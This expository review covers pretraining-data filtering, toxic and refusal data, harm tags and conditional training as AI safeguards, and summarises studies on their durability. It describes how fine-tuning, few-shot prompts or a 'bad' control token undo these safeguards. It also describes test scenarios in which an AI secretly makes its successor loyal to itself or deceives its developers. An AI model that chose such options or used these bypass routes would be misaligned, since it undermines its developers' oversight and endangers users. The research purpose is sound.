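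The difference was clearest when the researchers trained the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles instead. Circuit breaking soon stopped working, and the models' knowledge of hazardous biology came back even though the articles hadn't taught it. The knowledge had been there all along, and circuit breaking had only blocked access to it. The filtered models' scores didn't improve, because those models had no hidden knowledge to recover. This is probably the study's best evidence that filtered models really lack the knowledge.

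Shilov and colleagues measured how much text the Wikipedia models needed before they could predict biology as well as a model trained without any filter:

| How the researchers removed biology | Biology text needed to recover it |
|---|---|
| Training the finished model to suppress the subject | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 92 million tokens |
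| Knowledge localization | 92 million tokens |

The full set of articles contained about 137 million tokens of biology (3.7 per cent of 3.7 billion). A filtered model therefore needed more than half as much biology text as the original corpus contained. It had to learn most of the subject, with some help from what it already knew about language and neighbouring fields. The model with suppressed knowledge needed only about a tenth as much text.

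O'Brien and colleagues don't claim that this would stop a determined opponent. Someone with the equipment and skill for a hundred steps of training could easily run thousands more. The researchers think finding good material would be harder, and point out that creating the WMDP questions and their supporting collections cost more than $200,000. A group that already has the right papers and the expertise to select them would find this easier. The protection therefore depends on how scarce the removed material is outside the model, and filtering can do little to protect knowledge available in any university library.

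### Supplied text and search tools

Supplying the material in a prompt requires no training, and it worked well in the open-book test. Filtering and circuit breaking can complement each other, because filtering keeps the knowledge out of the weights and circuit breaking interferes with the model's use of it from a prompt. But when O'Brien and colleagues combined supplied text with further training, every defence they tested failed.

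One argument made in 2025 is that models that look things up are less of a worry because they add little for a person who could find the information with the same search tool. This is reasonable for a chatbot that finds and repeats a passage. It is weaker for an agent, a system that carries out tasks over many steps, because an agent can also compare sources, notice what is missing and apply what it has read. Developers now build models for such work, including Beam. The help a user gets from such a system may depend more on its general skill, which filtering is designed to leave intact, than on the facts stored in its weights.

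A company that runs a model on its own computers has more options. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it could leave hazardous biology out of the training text and keep it in a separate database, which the model could search only for trusted users, such as researchers developing vaccines. The model's tendency to use whatever it reads would then be an advantage. The company would have to decide who gets access, because the model has learned nothing that would help it decide.

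## Removing examples of bad behaviour

Filtering can stop a model from learning facts about viruses, but bad behaviour usually requires no special facts. A model that can write a friendly letter has the vocabulary and grammar to write an abusive one, even if a developer removes every abusive letter from its training text. Removing those letters helps only if it makes the model less inclined to write abusively.

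Three studies tested this by changing the pretraining text. They looked at toxic language, compliance with harmful requests, and the choices a model makes when it plays an AI system whose interests conflict with its developers'.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1 billion weights on about 20 billion tokens of C4, a collection of web pages with nearly all the toxic language filtered out. They trained others on the same pages plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They increased the share of 4chan posts in steps of 5 percentage points, up to 25 per cent of the total, and trained two models on each mixture.

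The models then continued 3,000 prompts from each of two collections, Toxigen and Real Toxicity Prompts, and an automatic tool scored the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 100. Some of the Toxigen prompts are hostile to minorities. Real Toxicity Prompts consists of unfinished texts chosen because GPT-2 tends to produce toxic text when continuing them.

| Treatment after pretraining | Toxigen, clean text | Toxigen, 10% 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts, clean text | Real Toxicity Prompts, 10% 4chan |
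|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

Without further treatment, the model trained on clean text was the less toxic of the two, so filtering helped. But it still scored 41 on Toxigen, so it had not learned to avoid toxicity from seeing hardly any toxic text.

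After every treatment, the model that had read 4chan was less toxic than the clean one. Li and colleagues think this is because it represented toxicity more clearly. Steering works by finding a direction in the model's internal activity that separates toxic text from harmless text, then pushing the activity the other way while the model writes. A network has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so features share directions. The researchers measure the overlap for a feature *i* as

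entanglement of i = the largest |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other features j

where each v is a direction of length 1. The result is 0 if the feature has a direction of its own and 1 if it lies along the same line as another. In a tiny network that had to fit 12 features into 4 dimensions, features that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the rest, and they became less so as the researchers added examples. If toxicity is rare in the training text, its direction may overlap with that of something harmless, and steering would then disturb both.

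The evidence from the full-sized models is weaker. Probes that sorted toxic from harmless text were, on average, about one percentage point more accurate in a model trained with 25 per cent 4chan data than in the one trained on clean data. But the probes reached high accuracy in more parts of the 4chan-trained model, and steering uses only the 30 parts where they are most accurate.

Strong steering also made the 4chan model much worse at predicting ordinary text. Weak steering is the fairer comparison, since it hardly affected either model's predictions. The benefit of the 4chan posts shrank once they made up more than about 10 per cent of the training text. In a further test with 200 adversarial prompts, 46 per cent of attacks succeeded against the clean model under strong steering and 38.5 per cent against the 4chan model, a difference that could be due to chance.

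To follow a prohibition, a model must recognise disallowed cases and decline them. Training on 4chan data made models better at recognising toxic text but, by itself, also made them more likely to produce it. The models became less toxic only when researchers added something else, such as labelled examples of toxic text or an instruction.

### Replacing harmful text instead of deleting it

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, compared filtering with several ways of replacing what a filter removes. Their models had 1.7 billion weights. They scored web text for harm from 0 to 5 and first trained a model only on text that scored 0. They then added other material in stages:

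- Another language model rewrote text that scored 1 to 3 so that it explained the harm. For example, a page displaying a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent tells a child about racism.
- Text that scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which somebody makes a harmful request and receives a polite refusal with a reason.
- "Moral education" turned those dialogues into articles about why the conduct is wrong.
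- Harm tags marked harmful passages with a special token, inserted at random places amounting to 5 per cent of the passage's length.

All the models then received the same assistant training, which included examples of refusals, and afterwards complied with very few harmful requests. To see whether this would last, the researchers fine-tuned the models on school mathematics, which is unrelated to safety, and tested them again.

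| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded after the mathematics (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8 |
| Harmless text only | 43.8 |
| With rewritten text added | 33.6 |
| With refusal dialogues added | 25.1 |
| With moral education added | 20.0 |
| With harm tags, and a search that uses them | about 8.4 |

Filtering alone made the model slightly worse than no filtering, by five points, while the added material improved it by much more. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. The model had seen refusals during its training as an assistant, though, so the result concerns how well those refusals lasted.

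The paper credits moral education with the largest gain, but by its own figures moral education lowered the success rate by 5.1 points, less than the refusal dialogues (8.5) or the rewritten text (10.2). The materials were added one after another, so the table doesn't show what effect each would have had alone.

Because the harm tag appears only in harmful passages, the model learns to give it a high probability when the text turns harmful. While the model writes, a search procedure keeps several possible continuations and discards the half in which the tag is most probable as the next token. Some of the fall to 8.4 per cent therefore comes from the search, and anyone who has the weights can run the model without it. When the researchers introduced the tags only during the later training as an assistant, about 30 per cent of harmful requests succeeded after the training on mathematics.

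A tag is direct negative evidence, and it requires the developer to keep the harmful text, since there would otherwise be nothing to tag.

In a follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained similar models on harmless text and added the other material from the start, after 20 per cent of pretraining, after 60 per cent, or never. With ordinary text generation, the base model that never received the material was the least safe, and those that received it after 20 or 60 per cent were the safest. Adding it from the start worked best with the search that uses tags. The model that started at 60 per cent saw less of the material than the one that had it from the start, so safety can't depend only on the amount. But all four models were trained on filtered text, so the comparison doesn't show whether filtering is worse than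 leaving the web text alone.

### Stories about AI systems

Filtering did help in the third study. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models behave badly partly because their training data contains so much text about AI systems behaving badly, from science fiction and AI safety research. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens and varied only the text about AI.

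For one model, a filter removed pretraining documents that contained terms such as "Skynet" or "large language models", or that contained both a word like "robot" and a word like "kills" or "deceives". It flagged 9.3 per cent of the data for the main phase of pretraining. In the final phase it flagged 7.9 per cent, including a news article about the ethics of military AI. Two other models were trained on the unfiltered text plus about 1 per cent of artificial documents. One model's artificial documents described AI systems that behave badly in high-stakes situations, and the other's described AI systems that behave well in them.

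The test had 4,174 questions. Each put the model in the position of an AI system and offered two actions, one of them misaligned (contrary to what its developers want). In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own. The artificial documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 tested whether the effect carried over to situations the documents didn't cover.

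The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. The last two columns show the results after post-training, when the researchers also told the model that it was a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

| Pretraining text | Base model, covered situations | Base model, other situations | Post-trained, covered situations | Post-trained, other situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 | 34 | 31 |
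| Filtered | 31 | 22 | 28 | 23 |
| Unfiltered, with bad examples added | 51 | 40 | 21 | 15 |
| Unfiltered, with good examples added | 9 | 6 | 9 | 7 |

Filtering lowered the rate of misaligned actions by 14 percentage points in the covered situations and 18 in the others, but less than half of this reduction remained after post-training. Good examples lowered the rate far more, and their effect lasted. Adding filtering to good examples helped little. After post-training, a model with both chose the misaligned action 7 per cent of the time in the covered situations, compared with 9 per cent for a model with good examples alone.

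The model in the third row, trained with extra bad examples, started out worst but ended up better than both the unfiltered and the filtered models. Like Li and colleagues, Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training corrects bad behaviour more easily if the model has seen plenty of it. The improvement appeared only when the bad examples were spread through the whole of pretraining. When the researchers added them only in the last 9 per cent of the base model's training, or in an extra stage after it, the post-trained models chose the misaligned action 42 and 43 per cent of the time, more often than the unfiltered model did. Those models had also seen only about a tenth as many bad examples, or fewer, so either the timing or the amount could explain the difference. A developer could hardly rely on adding bad examples as a safety measure.

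Questions with two options are a crude test of behaviour. Random guessing gives 50 per cent, so the unfiltered model's 45 per cent could reflect confusion as much as bad intentions. The researchers showed each question with the options in both orders, so a model that always chose the first option would also score 50 per cent. The unfiltered model had the strongest bias towards one position, so some of the improvement from filtering may only mean that the filtered model responded more to the content of the options. The models also could not decline to answer. Choosing a letter is very different from carrying out a plan over many steps, which these models were too weak to do.

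The good examples didn't protect the models against harmful fine-tuning. All four models began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects after the researchers fine-tuned them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless suggestions about sport. None of the four kinds of pretraining text was consistently better at preventing this. Long fine-tuning on harmless programming and multiple-choice questions, however, left the rates about where they were after post-training.

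### What good examples supply

Adults learning an invented language avoided the phrase "chila kem" only if they had heard another phrase used in the situations that called for it. A filter that removes text about AI systems removes such situations too, so the model never reads about an AI that could resist being shut down but lets its operators go ahead.

Examples of good behaviour work much like preemption, because they show both the situation and the alternative to behaving badly. When a document describes an AI that could deceive its developers but tells them the truth, training favours the honest continuation over others. Maini and colleagues' refusal dialogues do the same for harmful requests.

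Another experiment by Tice and colleagues fits this account. They gave filtered models fiction with admirable AI characters, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful AI companion. The stories worked much less well than the documents about high-stakes situations. Such stories seldom show an AI turning down a chance to seize power, so a reader learns little about what the AI would do if it had one. But the documents also resembled the test questions more closely, and stories spend many words on scenery and plot. The experiment can't show which of these differences explains the result.

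The comparison with preemption has limits. Many of the documents explain why the AI rejected the bad option, which is closer to being told a rule than to hearing "made the baby laugh" repeatedly. Also, a test with two options measures only which one the model prefers. As with "laughed me", a good example could make the bad action more probable too, and the test would still show an improvement if the good action became more probable by a larger amount.

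### Knowledge and disposition

If filtering works for hazardous biology and does so little against toxic language, something must distinguish the two. O'Brien and colleagues propose that the difference is between knowledge and propensity, or what we have been calling disposition. Their hypothesis can be set out in four steps:

1. Some harmful acts need precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a small part of its training text.
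2. A filter can remove nearly all of that part, and without the knowledge the model can't perform the act however willing it is.
3. Other harmful acts need only a disposition, such as a readiness to insult people or to attempt whatever a user asks. Ordinary text supplies the rest.
4. Removing examples of these acts therefore leaves the model able to perform them, and may make it worse at recognising them, which it needs to do in order to resist.

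O'Brien and colleagues speculate that filtering can therefore be a durable safeguard against the first kind of act but not the second. They tested this on two of Maini and colleagues' models, one trained on ordinary web text and one on filtered text, after both had been trained as assistants. The filtered model was only slightly harder to corrupt with further training on 3,900 harmful examples, and much easier to corrupt with a prompt containing several examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues warn that models this small may not be representative.

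*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) offers some indirect support. It describes small models trained on artificial tasks, each with a good and a bad way of responding. The models learned the good way first, and then learned the bad way in one narrow area. On easy tasks, the bad way spread to other areas about equally far however much of it the models had seen in pretraining. On hard tasks, it spread further in models that had seen more of it, with a measure of relative spread rising from about 0.20 to 0.37. So removing bad examples from pretraining reduced the spread only where the bad behaviour was difficult to produce.

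Tice and colleagues' results are harder to fit into this argument. A tendency to deceive one's developers looks like a disposition, yet filtering reduced it. Part of the reduction may come from the bias towards one position. The third step may also conflate being a disposition with having scattered sources. Examples of rudeness appear all over the web, but the idea that an AI would secretly pass its own goals to its successor comes from a fairly small body of writing. A filter can remove most of it, much as it can remove papers on virology. On this view, the effect of filtering depends on how concentrated the sources are, and dispositions only tend to have scattered ones.

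*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that filtering out a whole field of science or engineering can make a durable safeguard, but filtering out a niche scientific topic does not. The narrower filter is probably less durable because the rest of the field remains in the training text, so the model has less to relearn.

The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) similarly says that filtering seems to limit harmful capabilities more effectively when developers apply it to broad domains of knowledge than to narrower behaviours. It adds that researchers don't yet fully understand how the contents of training data relate to what a model can do. The report isn't independent confirmation of *Deep Ignorance*, since Stephen Casper, who led that paper with O'Brien, belongs to the report's writing group. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*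 (2026) likewise contrasts complex scientific knowledge, which models may robustly lack, with simpler tendencies such as toxicity.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is more hopeful about behaviour. It describes emerging research that changes pretraining data to build strong safeguards against harmful propensities as well as capabilities. The two views are compatible because these changes include adding text as well as removing it, and the good results for behaviour come mostly from adding text.

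### Persuasion, fraud and hacking

Many harmful acts combine knowledge with disposition, and for these the hypothesis gives a different answer for each part.

Persuasion is almost entirely a disposition and depends little on specialised knowledge. A model learns to persuade from speeches, advertisements, product reviews and letters asking for money, and no filter could remove all of these without ruining the model. Deleting manuals on manipulation would remove some named techniques, but the facts that make a message effective, such as what a particular person fears, usually come from the user or the conversation.

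Fraud is a more mixed case, because only some kinds require specialised knowledge. A model can learn enough from ordinary family letters to write a message in which a supposed grandson asks for bail money, so filtering the training data would do little to prevent it. Getting a forged invoice past a particular bank's checks requires knowing what the checks are. If only a few documents describe them, filtering out those documents could make this kind of fraud harder. It would not make the model more likely to refuse to help, though, and a user who knew how the checks worked could describe them to the model.

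Hacking depends much more on knowledge, but defenders need the same knowledge. To repair a flaw, a programmer has to understand how someone could exploit it, so a page that explains the flaw helps both attackers and defenders. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* leaves open whether filtering can limit abilities as intertwined as these.

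## From a gap to a prohibition

Visitors who read "Staff may use this entrance" usually conclude that they may not use it, although the sign doesn't mention them. Somebody carrying a cat who reads "No dogs" usually concludes that the cat is allowed. In both cases people infer what is allowed from what the sign leaves out, which none of the filtered models did. But people start from a rule, and what they infer depends on whether the rule permits or forbids something.

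### Two ways to settle an unmentioned case

A closure principle is an assumption that settles cases the rules don't mention. Natural liberty allows whatever no rule forbids, while residual prohibition forbids whatever no rule allows. In *Moral Learning in the Open Society*, Gaus and Nichols found that people learning a set of moral rules adopt one or the other depending on whether the rules are prohibitions or permissions.

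Nichols and Gaus (2018) had predicted this result in *Unspoken Rules* from the way people teach. In one of their experiments, American adults read about mice that follow a rule book with only two rules. In *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 80 adults. The mice live on a farm with a red, a blue, a yellow and a green barn. Half the adults read that mice are allowed to visit the red and yellow barns, and the other half read that mice must not visit them. Another 40 adults read that mice *must* visit them. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 6, how permissible, forbidden and obligatory it was for one of the mice to visit the green barn.

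| Rules about the red and yellow barns | Green barn permissible | Green barn forbidden | Green barn obligatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two permissions | 1.93 | 5.02 | 1.34 |
| Two prohibitions | 5.74 | 1.52 | 2.36 |
| Two obligations | 4.02 | 2.68 | 1.32 |

None of the three rule books mentioned the green barn. Adults thought it was off limits when the rule book listed two permissions, and open when it listed two prohibitions. They were more divided when it listed two obligations. They tended not to call the visit forbidden, but their average rating for "permissible" wasn't reliably above the midpoint of 3.5.

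Under Bayes' rule, the same omission can be evidence for or against a prohibition, depending on what the teacher is listing. Suppose a teacher listing prohibitions remembers each one 80 per cent of the time, and the learner at first thinks the green barn is as likely to be forbidden as not. The list will omit the barn with probability 0.2 if it is forbidden and 1 if it isn't, so the omission lowers the probability that it is forbidden from 0.5 to 0.2 / (0.2 + 1), or about 0.17. If the teacher is listing permissions instead, the same arithmetic lowers the probability that the barn is *allowed* to about 0.17.

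The story made these inferences unusually easy because participants knew that the book had only two rules, that an older mouse taught them, and that the rules covered visiting barns. Nichols and Gaus also tested less clear-cut cases, in which people who learned one permission and one prohibition still tended to treat unmentioned acts as allowed. Natural liberty therefore seems to be the default, though the tendency was weaker when an act could do harm.

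Young children are stricter than adults. Stegall and colleagues told the story to 103 children aged four to six. Of those who heard two permissions, 23 of 34 said it was not okay for Marky to enter the green barn. Of those who heard two prohibitions, 25 of 35 said it was okay, and the older children were more likely to say so. Of those who heard two obligations, 23 of 33 said it was not okay, whereas adults had leaned towards saying it was okay. *Reasoning Beyond Explicit Rules* (2026), which tested 115 adults and 120 children, likewise found that children who learned prohibitions remained restrictive about new cases until the age of five.

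A reader who reasoned like the adults probably wouldn't learn a prohibition from filtered text. Written rules about dangerous things tend to be prohibitions, and adults who have read prohibitions treat whatever the rules don't mention as allowed. If a filter removes a subject along with every rule against it, the remaining rules don't mention that subject. People might still hesitate if they could see that an act was harmful, but the filter also removes much of the text that would show the harm.

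### What a teacher doesn't show

Children also draw conclusions from what a teacher leaves out of a demonstration. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011), in *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, gave 85 preschoolers a toy made of coloured pipes. Pulling a yellow tube made it squeak, and it also had a hidden light, a pad that played notes and a mirror inside a tube. In one group, an adult said she would show the children how her toy worked, then made it squeak. A second group saw the same demonstration, but she broke off right after it because she had forgotten to write something down. A third group saw an adult who had "just found" the toy make it squeak by accident, and a fourth saw no demonstration. The adult then invited every child to play and work out what the toy did.

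| What the child saw | Seconds of play | Kinds of action tried | Share of play spent on the squeak | Other functions found (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A complete lesson | 119 | 4.0 | 68% | 0.72 |
| An interrupted lesson | 180 | 5.3 | 53% | 1.30 |
| An accidental discovery | 133 | 5.9 | 38% | 1.20 |
| No demonstration | 206 | 6.2 | – | 1.15 |

Children who had a complete lesson explored less than the others on every measure. Bonawitz and colleagues explain this with the same reasoning that applies to the barns. A teacher who knows the toy, wants to help and has time to finish would have shown any other functions, so her not showing any is evidence that there are none. An adult who is interrupted or doesn't know the toy gives no such evidence. This is strong sampling with the added assumption that the teacher chooses examples to be as useful as possible.

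The children drew a conclusion about what the toy could do. They probably didn't think the other parts were off limits, since the adult had just encouraged them to explore. So even an ideal teacher's silence suggests only that there is nothing more to find, unless the lesson is about what is allowed.

The audience also matters. In a second experiment, children explored less after overhearing an adult teach another child, but not after watching her teach another adult. The other child probably knows as little as they do, whereas a teacher might skip things that an adult already knows or wouldn't care about. Most text on the web is like the lesson for the adult. People write it for readers who already know a great deal and leave out whatever those readers would find obvious or dull, so a model has little reason to treat an omission as instruction.

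Somebody who filters a model's training text is a different kind of teacher, one who knows the subject and withholds it on purpose. MIT News' *The whole truth* describes 2014 experiments in which Hyowon Gweon, Laura Schulz and two colleagues studied how children respond to such a teacher. Six- and seven-year-olds first explored a toy until they knew everything it did. Some had a toy with four functions, and others had a nearly identical toy with only one. They then watched a puppet teach another puppet about the toy by demonstrating a single function. Children whose toy had four functions rated the teacher much less helpful than the other children did. When the same teacher later demonstrated one function of a new toy, the children who had seen him leave functions out explored it more thoroughly.

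Gweon and Asaba (2018), in *Order Matters*, found the same pattern of ratings in another 28 children of that age. Four- and five-year-olds rated the secretive teacher lower only if they had seen a fully informative one first. Gweon and Asaba think younger children struggle to think of what the teacher could have shown, and they point to a similar difficulty with language. Many children under six accept "the boy ate some cookies" when he ate them all, because it doesn't occur to them that the speaker could have said "all". The beginners in Spanish may have had the same trouble with preemption.

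So a learner who discovers a deliberate omission stops assuming that the teacher has covered everything and starts looking for what is missing. This is reasonable, but it is nearly the opposite of what a developer would hope for from a model trained on filtered text.

### When a missing entry means "no"

In computer science, under the closed-world assumption, any statement missing from a database is considered false. If an airline's timetable lists no Tuesday flight from Oslo to Lima, the conclusion is that there isn't one. Under the open-world assumption, the answer would be "unknown".

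The closed-world assumption is sound only if the record is complete. An airline can guarantee this for its own flights, but a hospital can't assume that a patient with no recorded allergies has none, because staff may not have asked. If a clerk deletes every flight to Peru from the airline's timetable, a query for flights to Peru will wrongly return "no". Filtering a training corpus deliberately makes it incomplete in the same way.

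Even a complete record yields a prohibition only when combined with a rule to refuse whatever is missing from it. In an office building whose doors open for people on a list, absence from the list works as a prohibition because somebody programmed the locks to refuse every unlisted card. A different program could use the same list to open the door for strangers and sound a chime.

If a language model can tell that a question belongs to a subject filtered out of its training data, a developer might need to add only the instruction to refuse such questions. Rathi and Radford tested this idea in their study of filtering single tokens.

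### Taking medicine out of the text

Rathi and Radford removed medicine from a large collection of educational web pages while trying to keep neighbouring subjects such as biology. They defined medicine to include symptoms, treatments, drugs and viruses, but not psychology, public health or pregnancy. They wanted to study dangerous abilities directly, but couldn't afford to train models large enough to have them. The models they trained had 61 million to 1.8 billion weights.

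Labelling individual tokens is harder than labelling documents, because a word like "virus" can belong to medicine or computer security. The researchers began with a tool that breaks a Google model's internal activity into thousands of features. A language model described each feature in words, and the researchers kept 600 that were clearly medical. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. They then extended the label to any neighbouring token that activated at least one, so that it could cover all of "insert the catheter" and not just the last word. They used these labels to train a small classifier that uses the text on both sides of a token, and ran it on the entire collection.

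About 77 per cent of documents contained at least one medical word. A document-level classifier marked 18 per cent of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were labelled medical. A document filter would therefore discard a lot of non-medical text and still leave medical words in many of the remaining documents.

The researchers compared document filtering with the two token-level methods described at the start, loss masking (which keeps the medical words as context) and removal (which replaces them with placeholders). They measured the damage by calculating how much computation an ordinary model would need to predict medical articles equally well. At the largest model size, it would need about one-thirtieth as much as a model trained with document filtering and less than one seven-thousandth as much as one trained with removal.

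The models' training text grew in proportion to their size, so the computation grew roughly with the square of the size. A 7,000-fold reduction in computation therefore corresponds to a model about 84 times smaller. On medical text, the model with 1.8 billion weights was about as good as an ordinary one with about 20 million. With document filtering, a model of the same size was about as good as an ordinary one with 330 million.

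Measuring prediction favors these methods because they switch off training on the very predictions being measured. Rathi and Radford make this point about loss masking, so they also gave the largest models multiple-choice questions from medical exams. All the filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of questions. Their scores in other subjects hardly changed, apart from a slight drop in biology with the token-level methods.

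Three further experiments show what the method depends on:

- Timing matters. When the researchers began loss masking only after 40 per cent of training, it was about ten times less effective.
- So does the accuracy of the labels. When they flipped some labels at random, the first few errors did the most harm. A stricter threshold can make up for a poor classifier, but it also removes more harmless text, and the models then get worse at everything.
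- Further training can bring the subject back, though more slowly than after unlearning, in which developers try to erase a subject from a finished model. The largest model recovered from a leading unlearning method with about one-thirteenth of the medical text that it needed after removal. After document filtering the advantage over unlearning was much smaller, at 1.5 times.

### Answers from a model that never studied medicine

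Rathi and Radford then trained the largest models to chat and asked them common health questions. Another language model judged the answers. Those from models with token-level filtering were correct at most about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's, and they were three or four times less likely to be coherent or even relevant. The paper prints a random sample of answers, including these to a question about how adults usually get botulism:

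| Training text | Cause of botulism, according to the model |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Food contaminated with a particular bacterium (correct) |
| Document filtering | Food poisoning in general, including *Salmonella* and toxins from fungi |
| Loss masking | Bullying, peer pressure and social media |
| Removal | Cell division |

When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, all three filtered models replied with temperatures, as if "cold" meant cold weather. The model trained with removal recommended "regular lung cleaning" in its answer about lung cancer. The filtered models did not decline to answer in any of the sampled responses.

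These are the errors to expect when a model fills a gap from related text. The filter removed most uses of "cold" in the medical sense but left the ordinary sense, so the model used the ordinary one. It had even less relevant text on botulism, and its explanation was the kind that might follow a question about some other problem. The answers are useless to anyone hoping to misuse medical knowledge, but they could hurt someone who is ill and believes them. This gives a developer a good reason to want the model to refuse such questions as well as lack the knowledge to answer them.

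### Teaching the filtered models to refuse

The researchers next fine-tuned the chat models on health questions paired with a one-sentence refusal and general requests from the Alpaca dataset paired with normal answers. They then tested the models on new questions of both kinds. A model that had learned the intended rule would refuse the health questions and answer the rest. They repeated the training with three random seeds.

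The model trained with removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing general requests notably more often. Loss masking made little difference, and the model trained with it gave slightly fewer correct refusals than the unfiltered model. The model trained with document filtering did badly, refusing general requests almost as often as health questions.

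So a model can learn to refuse requests about a subject it is ignorant of, though Rathi and Radford had worried that ignorance might prevent this. Ignorance even helped, but only with one of the three methods. Document filtering may also have failed partly because of the form of the refusal. When the researchers taught the models to refuse with a single special token instead of a sentence, the document-filtered model rarely refused general requests and did only slightly worse than the unfiltered model on health questions, although removal still did best.

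Rathi and Radford suggest that a model trained on filtered data learns to refuse by distinguishing tokens it has trained on from tokens it hasn't. This is much easier than recognising toxic language, since insults mostly consist of words that also occur in polite text. This difference would explain why filtering made toxicity harder to control in other studies but made it easier for models to refuse medical questions in their study.

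Their account also fits the finding that only removal improved refusals. With removal, the model almost never reads a medical word like "botulism" during pretraining, so the word remains as unfamiliar as the unused tokens that Land and Bartolo studied. With loss masking, the model still reads the word in context many times but isn't trained to predict it. With document filtering, the word still appears in documents that the filter kept.

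However, the best result in the study came from text with a placeholder where each medical word had been, not from pure absence. The placeholder showed the model that part of the text was hidden, though not why. Learning where hidden words occur may also have helped the model recognise medical questions later. The experiment can't separate this effect from the strangeness of the medical words, because the researchers didn't test a version that deleted the words and closed up the space.

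### Unfamiliar is not the same as forbidden

If a model refuses whatever looks unfamiliar, it should have trouble telling one unfamiliar subject from another. Rathi and Radford tested this with probes on their 61-million-parameter models. The probes could separate research papers on neurology or infectious disease from non-medical text about as well in filtered models as in unfiltered ones. But they were much worse at separating neurology from infectious disease in the models with token-level filtering. They conclude that filtering doesn't allow fine-grained control over several removed subjects.

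Suppose a developer removes all medical text from the training data, then wants the model to refuse questions about lethal doses but direct questions about chest pain to an ambulance service. Both kinds of question would be unfamiliar to the model in the same way. The probe result comes from very small models, though. At small sizes, the filtered models were also worse at telling medical from non-medical tokens, and that gap closed as model size increased. The gap in telling medical subdomains apart might close too, but the researchers didn't test this in larger models.

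The refusal experiment didn't test the harder problem of accidental gaps, because its general requests concerned subjects that were well covered in the training text. A fairer test would include harmless subjects that rarely appear there, such as the rules of an obscure card game or the grammar of a language with few speakers. If unfamiliarity triggers the refusal, the model should refuse those questions too, like a speaker who rejects the passive of *defenestrate* because it sounds as strange as the passive of *last*. The model might also fail to refuse when someone describes an illness in everyday words, because those words are common in the training text.

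The gap gave the models a feature that distinguished health questions from the others, and a few examples of refusal could link that feature to refusing. But the gap itself didn't favour refusal, which the models learned entirely from the fine-tuning. If the researchers had paired health questions with cheerful reassurance instead, the same feature would presumably have helped the models learn to reassure people.

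Combining filtering with refusal training still has practical value, because a user who gets past the refusal of a model trained with removal gets only a wrong answer, such as that cell division causes botulism. Rathi and Radford recommend using filtering alongside other safeguards for this reason, and because a user can still supply the missing text. They also suggest that a company could offer the filtered model to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users. The company could make the capable model by training the filtered one on the missing material, which would cost much less than training a new model from scratch.

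### Labels instead of gaps

An older method keeps all the text in the training data and labels it as good or bad. Tomasz Korbak and colleagues proposed this method, called conditional training, in the 2023 paper *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. An automatic scorer rates each passage, for example for toxicity, and the developer puts a special token before it that means either "good" or "bad". The model learns from all the text, including what kind of text follows each token. When people use the model, the developer starts its output with the "good" token. Google's PaLM 2, from the same year, used similar control tokens for toxicity, and the harm tags in Maini and colleagues' models are also similar.

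A label can teach a model distinctions that a gap in the training data can't. It can separate a cruel sentence from a kind one made of the same words, because it doesn't depend on any word being unfamiliar. A developer could also give each subject its own label, so that the model learns to treat lethal doses differently from chest pain. Rare but harmless subjects, such as an obscure card game, get the "good" label, so the labels don't teach the model to treat rare subjects as bad.

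But the label only marks the passages that the scorer rated badly. The model learns to write both kinds of passage, and it avoids the bad kind because the developer always asks for the good kind. Conditional training is therefore a poor safeguard for dangerous knowledge in a model with public weights, since anyone can start the output with the "bad" label.
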